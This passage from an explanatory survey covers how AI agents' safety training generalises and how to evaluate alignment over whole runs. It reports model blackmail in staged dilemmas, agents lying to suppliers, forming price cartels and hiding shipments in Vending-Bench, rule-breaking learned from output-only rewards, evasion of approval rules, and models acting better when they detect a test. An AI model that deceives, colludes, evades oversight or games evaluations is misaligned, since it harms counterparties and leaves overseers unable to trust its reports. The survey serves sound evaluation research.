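This is strong evidence that an intervention made entirely of single replies can change what a model does with tools. It also helps explain why other one-shot interventions don't. A steering example that pairs "10 dollars now" with "100 dollars after a week" shows only which answer is preferred. Good advice describes what might go wrong, who has the authority to decide and which alternatives exist. A model can apply those considerations to new situations, whereas a bare refusal mostly teaches it how to respond to one kind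 of prompt. The personas that carried over best to repeated games had a similar advantage because they stated what the agent should care about.

Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can also make the test a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. The blackmail test alone would have made the two models look about equally safe. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

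Training on documents helped, as did training on conversations. Texts about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Later training therefore need not erase values that a developer instills early, at least when it also aims at harmlessness.

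Kutasov and colleagues also made their chat training look more like agent work. The original exercises mostly contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt. The new versions kept the user's message but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved faster on the dilemma tests. The researchers call the benefit substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results section. Because they changed the system prompts at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

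All these results come from short, staged dilemmas. Each test gives the model a goal and one obviously tempting act, then records whether the model does it. The results show that values learned in chat can carry over to a new role and format. They don't show whether those values would persist through hundreds of ordinary decisions, where no single choice looks like a moral test and the model has to deal with the results of its earlier actions. The tests also don't require the model to calculate a continuation value, as a job searcher must, because it can reject blackmail without working out what will happen next.

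### Why safe behaviour may be harder to extend to new tasks

Better data can help only if the model can generalize from the tasks the data covers to other tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this generalization is inherently harder for safe behaviour than for competent behaviour.

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target on the far side of a banned area. If the target moves a metre to the left, the straight route to it barely changes, but the shortest route around the banned area may switch from the right side to the left. When predicting the route to a target between these two, a learner trained on both examples could average them and send the drone through the middle of the banned area.

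Mathematicians measure this kind of sensitivity with a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that produced it. A small constant means that similar inputs always have similar outputs. The argument applies it in four steps:

1. An agent learns from some tasks and has to infer how to behave in others.
2. The inference is easier when similar tasks call for similar behaviour.
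3. Safety requirements can make the right behaviour differ more between similar tasks.
4. Safe behaviour is therefore harder to extend to new tasks, even if the agent has learned it perfectly on the training tasks.

If this is right, it would not be enough to collect more answers on the same tasks, as DAgger does in the states a learner reaches. The agent would need more varied tasks or a better way of representing them.

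Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of the third step for a simple kind of control problem. The state x changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw

where u is the agent's action and w is a random disturbance. The reward penalizes large states and large actions, and a task specifies how heavily to penalize each part of the state. An unsafe controller maximizes the expected reward. A safe one maximizes the reward it would get if the disturbances were as harmful as possible, within a fixed limit. Each controller is a function of the task, and the theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the two functions.

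In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, B is 1 and the penalty on actions has weight 1, the theorem guarantees that

safe constant ≥ unsafe constant / (6 · |A|)

With A = 0.05, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. With A = 0.2, the lower bound falls to 0.83 times, so the safe controller may not be more sensitive. The theorem does not apply when A is above about 0.26.

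For larger states, the proof also requires A, B, D and the action penalties to be symmetric matrices whose product is the same in any order, plus a technical condition on how their extreme values line up. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive even when these conditions failed. The theory covers only coping with disturbances, while the drone example is about avoiding a banned area. It measures sensitivity and relies on earlier research to link sensitivity to difficulty of learning.

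The theorem offers a reason why safety might fail on new tasks, but it doesn't explain why a value intervention should weaken as a run gets longer. A small A means that the current state has little direct influence on the next one, so the guaranteed gap is largest where the steps are least connected.

The experiments are closer to practice. In one, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, learned to use customer-records software by imitating GPT-5.2, which acted as either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The safe teacher was told, for example, to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid email addresses, while the unsafe teacher just did the task. The researchers measured how much the student's actions differed from its teacher's.

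| Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student learned both teachers' behaviour about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 9.4 points when it had learned from the safe teacher and by 1.1 when it had learned from the unsafe one. The gap was in the same direction but larger for a simulated drone, where errors on unseen targets were 145 and 194 with two kinds of safe teacher and 25 with the unsafe one.

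These are errors of imitation, so they don't show how often the student did something harmful. A departure from the safe teacher might be a forgotten warning or a different but acceptable wording. The comparison may also make safety look harder than it needs to be, because the safe teacher had the rules in its prompt and the student apparently had to work them out from examples. The paper lists only the task, the web pages and the past commands as the student's input. Claude was in a similar position when Anthropic trained it on refusals without reasons.

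Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between them. Teaching reasons may be one way to do this. "Tell the user before saving personal data" is the same rule in every task, even though the clicks needed to follow it differ. No one seems to have tested whether adding such explanations closes the gap in the customer-records experiment.

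### What training on agent tasks does to safety

Developers increasingly train models directly on agent tasks, usually to make them more capable. This can weaken the safety the models learned in chat, even when the new training data is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing and coding. The share of harmful web tasks that Llama-3.1-8B carried out rose from 23.8% to 61.9%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%.

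Part of the rise in completed harmful tasks reflects greater skill. Before the training, Llama completed only 2.4% of harmless tasks on a standard web test, so it would have failed at many harmful ones even when it didn't refuse. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, completed four times as many harmful web tasks after training, even though its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. In coding, however, all three open models refused less, which greater skill alone can't explain.

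The lost refusals could be recovered. When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama begin every reply with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task but completed fewer than half as many harmless ones as before. Automatically chosen opening phrases restored many refusals with little loss of useful work. The agent training seems to have changed how the model starts its replies, and refusal in chat depended heavily on those first words.

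Search agents have an additional problem because the results they retrieve become part of their input. A model without tools may refuse to explain how to track someone's location without consent, while a search agent may look up court cases, perhaps only to explain the law, and then summarize the tracking methods they describe. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that search agents produced harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that search-trained models still refused harmful requests in ordinary use, but that this inherited safety was brittle and the safety of their searches could fall by up to about 69%.

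Zhan and colleagues reduced harmful answers by over 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding safety and accuracy together. The model earned a reward for a final answer that was both safe and helpful, and a smaller reward or penalty for each search query. Bonuses for single steps can encourage an agent to repeat those steps, as the circling bicycle did. To guard against this, the researchers limited how many queries could earn a reward and allowed later ones to count for less.

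Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied how agents behave when they can gain by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. The prompt states the limit but the software doesn't enforce it, and exceeding it gets more work done. Shen trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a reward based either on the amount of work alone or on the amount of work minus a fixed penalty for any violation during the run.

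| Result | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Work done under a higher limit | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A violation is profitable if it earns more than any rule-following run could. The model trained only on work did more genuine work, so a developer who measured only output would have seen an improvement.

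If the best run within the rules earns 0.4 and the best run that breaks them earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.5 for breaking the rules makes compliance the better choice. The penalty depends on the whole history of the run, so an agent can't erase an early violation by ending in an acceptable state.

The behavior of the model trained with the penalty depended on the current limit. When Shen raised the limit, the model used the extra permission in 94% of attempts, so it hadn't just become reluctant to use the service. The training also helped on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules change partway through. For example, the owner might replace a validation rule after the agent's report has passed. The model completed these tasks without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone.

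Shen's experiment is better evidence about sequential behaviour than the staged dilemmas, because earlier actions change which rules apply later. It also shows that safety can transfer to new tasks when an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, a kind of training that Slutzky and colleagues' argument about imitation doesn't cover. But Shen tested only one small model, with explicit rules that a program could check, and few programs could check whether an agent had been fair or suitably patient. The penalty was also better at preventing violations than at correcting them, removing only some from a model that had already learned to profit from them.

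Safety training on agent tasks may last longer than safety training in chat. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks in which most requests are legitimate but risky. One request is to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, but it doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a number and changed the record before safety training, but asked for the dose afterward.

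All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety at first, between about 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3, although their developers had already given many of them safety training. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut then trained four models to prefer safer runs and, in a second stage, more helpful ones, and tested them on tasks held out from training. The measure of how much safety survived was:

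persistence = (safety first, then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

Each term is a model's safety score after that training. For example, if a model scored 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training.

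The safety gains lasted, but across all the training schedules, models that became safer also became less helpful, even when they were trained on both goals at once. The training data included runs that did well on both, for example by looking up the missing information before acting, but the models learned to stop and ask more readily than to investigate.

Plaut's result seems to contradict Hahm and colleagues, who found that training on harmless agent tasks eroded safety. The results may differ because the models learned to be safe in different settings. Hahm and colleagues started with models that their developers had already trained to be safe, whereas Plaut first trained safety on the same kind of agent tasks that the helpfulness training used. But the two studies also used different training methods and definitions of safety, and Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may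 have been too weak to undo much. A direct test would train one group of models to be safe in chat and another to be safe on agent tasks, then give both the same helpfulness training.

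## How to evaluate alignment over whole trajectories

Developers often check a model's values by asking what it would do in a described situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that these answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave.

### The argument against questionnaires

By a questionnaire, they mean a test that gives a model a short description, often with a fixed list of answers, and treats the reply as a sign of something as broad as safety or ethics. One example casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. The argument has five steps:

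1. Safety is a tendency to behave in certain ways, so a valid test of safety has to predict behaviour.
2. A questionnaire can predict an agent's behaviour only if the model's answers carry over to the agent, and if behaviour in some situations carries over to others.
3. Agents differ from models that answer questions in their inputs, their possible actions, their interaction with an environment and how they process information.
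4. The available evidence suggests that all four differences affect behaviour.
5. Researchers therefore shouldn't infer an agent's safety from a questionnaire unless they have shown that it predicts what the agent does.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference in inputs with an invented example. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. A working agent would find the news of its replacement in one email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would tell it that it could copy itself.

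The answers could still be informative if the model reacted to a description just as it would to the real situation, or if it could predict its own behaviour. To predict its behaviour, the model would have to know how it would act and report this honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that it knows, because its original training text can't include records of a model that didn't yet exist. They also point out that models sometimes tell people what they want to hear.

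The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Some of the evidence for it shows that agents are more capable or easier to misuse than plain models, which doesn't prove that questionnaires fail to identify the safer of two models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

The best defence of questionnaires is that they don't have to reproduce an agent's situation, as long as the answers correlate with behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between models' stated attitudes or intentions and their behaviour in the same session. The correlation was 0.40 after excluding a test of implicit bias, where theory predicts a mismatch between the two. Human studies typically find 0.25 to 0.50. Answers to general personality questions predicted almost nothing, so it helps to ask about the specific behaviour.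 In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated motivation also predicted which of two tasks they chose in separate sessions.

This reply shows that questionnaires provide some information, but a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in behaviour. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correlation was −0.53, so its answers tended to predict the opposite of its behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even in closely matched scenarios. *AgentHabit* (2026), which provides the evidence closest to agents, compared 14 models' descriptions of themselves with their conduct in everyday tasks on 23 points and found only a partial match.

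The gap between a model's answers and its conduct varies a lot between models. Gupta and colleagues showed that two models can refuse harmful requests about equally often in chat and still differ widely in how often they make unsafe tool calls. If the gap were constant, a developer could test an intervention by measuring the change in answers alone. Because it isn't, a questionnaire is reasonable for choosing which interventions to test first, but the test itself has to run the model as an agent.

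### Six ways to score a run

Suppose a company has three agents, and asks each to buy 120 office chairs for at most $12,000 in a run of 50 steps. Any order over $1,000 needs a manager's approval, and the agents must not lie to suppliers. All three deliver the chairs within budget, but each does something questionable:

- *Split orders.* One agent places 12 orders of $950 with the same supplier and never asks for approval. Each order costs $40 more than it would have as part of a single bulk order.
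- *Repaired mistake.* Another orders $1,900 worth of chairs without approval at step 12. At step 15 it notices, cancels the order for a $60 fee and tells the manager. It gets approval for everything it buys afterwards.
- *Lie.* The last agent gets approval, but at step 30 it falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. The supplier cuts $150 from the bill.

An evaluator could score these runs in at least six ways:

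- The *step score* is the share of steps that break no rule when the evaluator looks at each step alone.
- The *outcome score* depends only on the final state. Here, a run passes if 120 chairs arrive and cost no more than $12,000.
- For a *transcript judgment*, a person or a model reads the whole run and decides whether the agent respected the rules and their purpose.
- *Cumulative harm* is H = h₁ + h₂ + … + h₅₀, where hₜ is the avoidable loss that step t causes to anyone and that nobody later reverses. A run passes if H stays within a budget set in advance, here $200.
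- The *time to first violation* is the number of the first step that breaks a rule. If no step does, the evaluator knows only that the time is longer than the run.
- *Consistency* is how often the agent behaves the same way when it repeats the task. The last row of the table supposes 20 repeats for each agent.

| Measure | Split orders | Repaired mistake | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps passed | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
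| Outcome | pass | pass | pass |
| Transcript judgment | fail | pass, with a mistake noted | fail |
| Cumulative harm | $480, fail | $60, pass | $150, pass |
| First violation | none | step 12 | step 30 |
| Repeats with the same fault | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The agent that split its orders has a perfect step score, although it evaded the approval rule. The problem is visible only in the transcript and the running total. A step rule that added up recent orders from the same supplier would also catch it, but the evaluator would have to anticipate order splitting to write that rule.

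The repaired mistake and the lie have the same step score, and the time to first violation makes the repaired run look worse because it ignores everything after the violation, including any repair. That measure suits acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing a password.

Some published evaluations use an equally strict rule. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent carries out any violating action, ignoring actions that the agent only proposed or the software blocked. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested one safety classifier turn by turn, because a full run didn't fit in the classifier's context, and labelled the whole run unsafe if any turn was. In the chair example, this method would fail the repaired run and pass the split orders, while most managers would probably do the opposite.

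The lie passes the harm budget because $150 is less than $200. A budget suits losses that build up gradually, but it also permits any wrong whose measured harm is small enough, so an evaluator should add a list of acts that fail a run regardless of how much harm they do. Harm shouldn't take negative values, or an agent could offset a lie by finding a discount elsewhere. An agent that bought nothing would cause no harm, so the evaluator also has to report how much work each agent did.

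Step scores can measure progress as well as conduct. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses a model to label which subgoals each step of a long computer task serves, whether those subgoals are feasible, and whether the step advances or completes them. These labels show where a run went wrong, but a lie to a supplier would count as progress if it advanced a subgoal.

An average pass rate over repeated runs can hide how an agent fails, just as a per-step error rate can. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten tasks has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. An agent that always passes nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth has the same average pass rate, but its chance of passing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 90%.

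### How far to trust the judge

Reading thousands of long runs is too much work for people, so evaluators usually have another language model judge them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such judges on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones by changing one step in each. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, then sends the same final message as in the correct run.

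Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of each type, but it flagged their correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. The judge's paired discrimination for these faults was zero.

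When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it nearly always missed three of the four false promises that the program had added to replies. A smaller model was useless as a checker because it flagged every correct run.

Even with the good result, no false alarms in 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs contained a fault, a judge with that rate would be wrong about nearly half the runs it flagged.

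Judges do worse in some other tests. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a model read full transcripts, including every tool call, and missed 12 of 27 safety violations that a program had found by checking the tool calls against fixed rules. Giving the model the server's logs as well didn't help. Mohammadi's correct runs had only six steps, which may partly explain the better result there. Programs should therefore check any rule that can be written exactly in code, such as the $1,000 limit, and models should judge only questions that need interpretation.

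People disagree about such questions too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people agreed in 128 of 160 cases on whether a run was safe. The model judge agreed with them in 109 of those 128.

An imperfect judge makes an intervention look weaker than it is. If a judge flags a share s of bad runs and a share f of good ones, then:

observed change = (s − f) × true change

Suppose an intervention cuts the share of bad runs from 20% to 10%, and the judge has s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The judge will flag 24% of runs without the intervention and 17% with it, so the measured fall is 7 percentage points instead of 10. The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions. Steering can break this assumption by making text repetitive or odd, which may change how often the judge raises a false alarm. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* hides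 the condition from the judge, which prevents the bias that comes from knowing the condition but not this one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a whole evaluation with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known fault. If a model trained to lie scores well on an honesty evaluation, a good score on that evaluation is little evidence that any other model is honest.

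### Testing the intervention itself

The scores above describe a single agent. To measure an intervention, an evaluator needs runs with and without it, ideally in pairs that share the same task, simulated suppliers and random events. Pairing removes some of the variation between tasks. If the two results in a pair correlate at 0.6, the evaluator needs only 40% as many runs as it would without pairing. The benefit shrinks in longer runs because the two agents face increasingly different situations once their choices diverge.

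Evaluators can also use pairs of consecutive actions to check whether the intervention changed the agent's behavior at all. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave web agents different human values, recorded each run as a sequence of actions and counted every pair of consecutive actions. If a value affects behavior, runs with the same value should have more similar counts than runs with different values. Some agents cited a value in their reasoning but then followed an ordinary cue, such as clicking on a discount and giving universalism as the reason. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the value caused the click.

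#### The effect at each step

A plot of the effect by step shows whether it lasts. At each step t, the evaluator averages the difference over all pairs:

d(t) = average of [ y(t) with the intervention − y(t) without it ]

For the purchasing agents, y(t) could be 1 if the agent misleads someone at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose d(t) is −20 percentage points at the start and −5 at the end. The intervention may be wearing off, or the agents without it may have less reason to lie because they have already made their deals. The second explanation would shrink the difference even if the intervention still worked perfectly.

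#### Restarts from a shared midpoint

Restarting runs from the same point can separate these explanations. The evaluator saves the conversation and simulated world at step 25 of some runs with the intervention and some without it. The evaluator then continues from each saved point many times with the intervention on and many times with it off. The table gives invented results for the share of continuations that contain a violation.

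| First 25 steps | Intervention off afterwards | Intervention on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 30% | 18% |
| With the intervention | 20% | 8% |

Each row holds the past constant, so the 12-point fall across a row is the intervention's effect on the choices the agent still has to make. Each column holds the present policy constant, so the 10-point fall down a column comes from the better history. An evaluator who compared only ordinary runs would see a fall from 30% to 8% and might attribute all of it to changed values in the second half. If the figures differed down each column but not across each row, the intervention would have improved the early choices and then stopped working.

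The history includes both the conversation and the state of the world. To separate their effects, the evaluator can replace the conversation with a neutral summary and leave the orders and payments unchanged. If the intervention is a steering vector, the evaluator should also reprocess the earlier text with steering off, so that no cached activations from the steered run remain. Fine-tuning can't be switched off this way, but the evaluator can swap histories between the fine-tuned model and the original.

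Mohammadi's method changes one step and replays the run. An evaluator could also use it to insert an unapproved order at step 25 and see whether the intervention makes the agent more likely to cancel it.

#### Regret

A change in conduct may still be too small or too large. *Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of the one that the intended value recommends:

regret = V(π*) − V(π)

V measures a policy's worth according to the intended value, π* is the best policy by that measure, and π is the steered model's policy.

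In the job search with wages between 0 and 100 and no unemployment benefit, suppose the developer wants a discount factor of 0.95. The optimal reservation wage is then 72. The table gives each policy's value as the steady income per period that would be equally good.

| Reservation wage | Worth at β = 0.95 | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 62.3 | 13.9 |
| 63 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
| 72 | 76.2 | 0 |
| 90 | 65.5 | 10.7 |

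An intervention that raises the threshold from 27 to 63 moves it 80% of the way to the target but gains 92% of the possible benefit. One that raises it to 90 changes it more but gives a much worse result. A test that measured only the size of the change would rank the second intervention higher.

Regret has two drawbacks. The evaluator must know the best policy, which is possible in job search but rarely in practical work. For the purchasing task, a careful human buyer's results could serve as the benchmark instead. Regret also adds together the losses from weak values and from poor planning, so the evaluator can't tell from the total which one caused the shortfall.

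### How many runs it takes

Serious violations are often rare, and a test with no violations proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be about 0.1%. An agent that did a million tasks at that rate would commit about a thousand violations. (Mohammadi's figure of 3.6% for 100 runs is higher than 3/100 because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

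The runs have to be independent. The 3,000 steps in sixty 50-step runs don't count as 3,000 independent tests, because steps in the same run share a history. Reusing scenarios causes a similar problem. If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide roughly as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or 275, independent runs. The bound then rises to about 1.1%.

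Comparing two rates also takes many runs. An evaluator needs about 2,300 runs with the intervention and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, unless pairing the runs reduces the number.

Since runs are expensive, an evaluator might want to reuse old ones. *Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to the old runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight of a run as a product over its steps:

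weight = product over all steps of [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ]

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.55. The ratio is 1.1 at each step where a run took the first action and 0.9 where it took the second. A 50-step run that always took the first action has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and one that always took the second has a weight of about 0.005, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

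If the ratio at each step has variance v and the steps are independent, n old runs are worth about n / (1 + v)ᵀ new ones, where T is the length of a run. Here is what happens to 1,000 old runs:

| Probability of the first action, old → new | Steps | Worth in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.55 | 50 | 608 |
| 0.50 → 0.55 | 500 | 7 |
| 0.50 → 0.66 | 50 | about 8 |

Reweighting is therefore usable when an intervention changes behavior slightly over a short run, but interventions worth testing usually change more than that. The problem is worse for language models, because one action may be a reply of several hundred tokens, and its ratio is a product over those tokens.

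*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error in off-policy evaluation can double with each additional step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weighting each reward only by the steps that came before it doesn't always reduce the variance in runs of fixed length. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product of per-step probability ratios by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. That is difficult with a language agent whose state includes the whole conversation, because the same state almost never occurs twice.

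### Long-run evaluations in 2026

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the prompt, only the agent's final bank balance counts. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

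The balance measures only the outcome, so Andon Labs also reads the agents' reasoning and emails for misconduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows it made the number up. This rule is useful because models often misremember prices. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35.

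The table combines average balances and conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
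| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers |

The two highest earners behaved very differently, so a model's balance is a poor guide to its conduct. Good conduct also doesn't consistently reduce earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Astra, however, had the highest balance and told no lies.

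These findings rest on very few runs. Opus 5.5 never colluded in its four Arena games, but that result is compatible with a collusion rate of up to 53%. Its 30 or so refusals are stronger evidence. If they were independent, they would put the rate below about 10% per opportunity, but refusals within the same game are probably related. A year of Vending-Bench costs about $104 with Sol and $810 with Astra, so a larger test of 3,000 runs would cost about $312,000 with Sol or $2.4 million with Astra.

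An outcome score can also reward doing very little. In December 2026, Andon Labs reported on three models that each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, though it made no sales.

Automated alignment audits cover many more situations. In Anthropic's version, one model sets up scenarios and tries to draw out misconduct from the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.3 for overall misalignment, better than several other recent Claude models, and had the lowest rate of deception among them. TechFeed contrasts these results with an Arena test published five days later, in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke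 one.

Both results can be accurate. The audit averages over many kinds of situations, while the Arena repeats one in which breaking a promise increases profit and the prompt rewards only profit. An agent might also treat the Arena as a game in which bluffing is fair. But a developer who had seen only the audit would not have expected the broken agreements.

Other tests imitate the work a model will do after release. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, such as making unauthorized transactions or deleting data. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra triggered roughly half as many serious warnings as Sol. That is enough runs to detect rare problems if the monitor recognizes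 them. The result applies best to similar coding work, since a coding agent has few opportunities to mislead a supplier.

### Agents that recognize the test

Even a long, realistic run can give misleading results if the agent realizes it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, the model suspected the testers had planned the event. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and ranked 12th. Its suspicion may have lowered its score, so recognizing a test may not always make a model look better.

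Telling a model that it is being tested can change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. It still suggests that a good score in an obvious test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

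Anthropic also checks the model's internal states for signs that it recognizes a test. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. The judge found this influence in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the published results don't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

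Paired runs can provide that estimate. The evaluator runs the agent with and without the intervention and, in each case, with and without a line that reveals the test. Suppose the intervention cuts violations by 20 points when the line is present and by 3 points when it is absent. Most of the apparent benefit would then depend on the agent knowing it is being tested. The comparison is imperfect because the agent may recognize the test without the line, so runs without the line should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.
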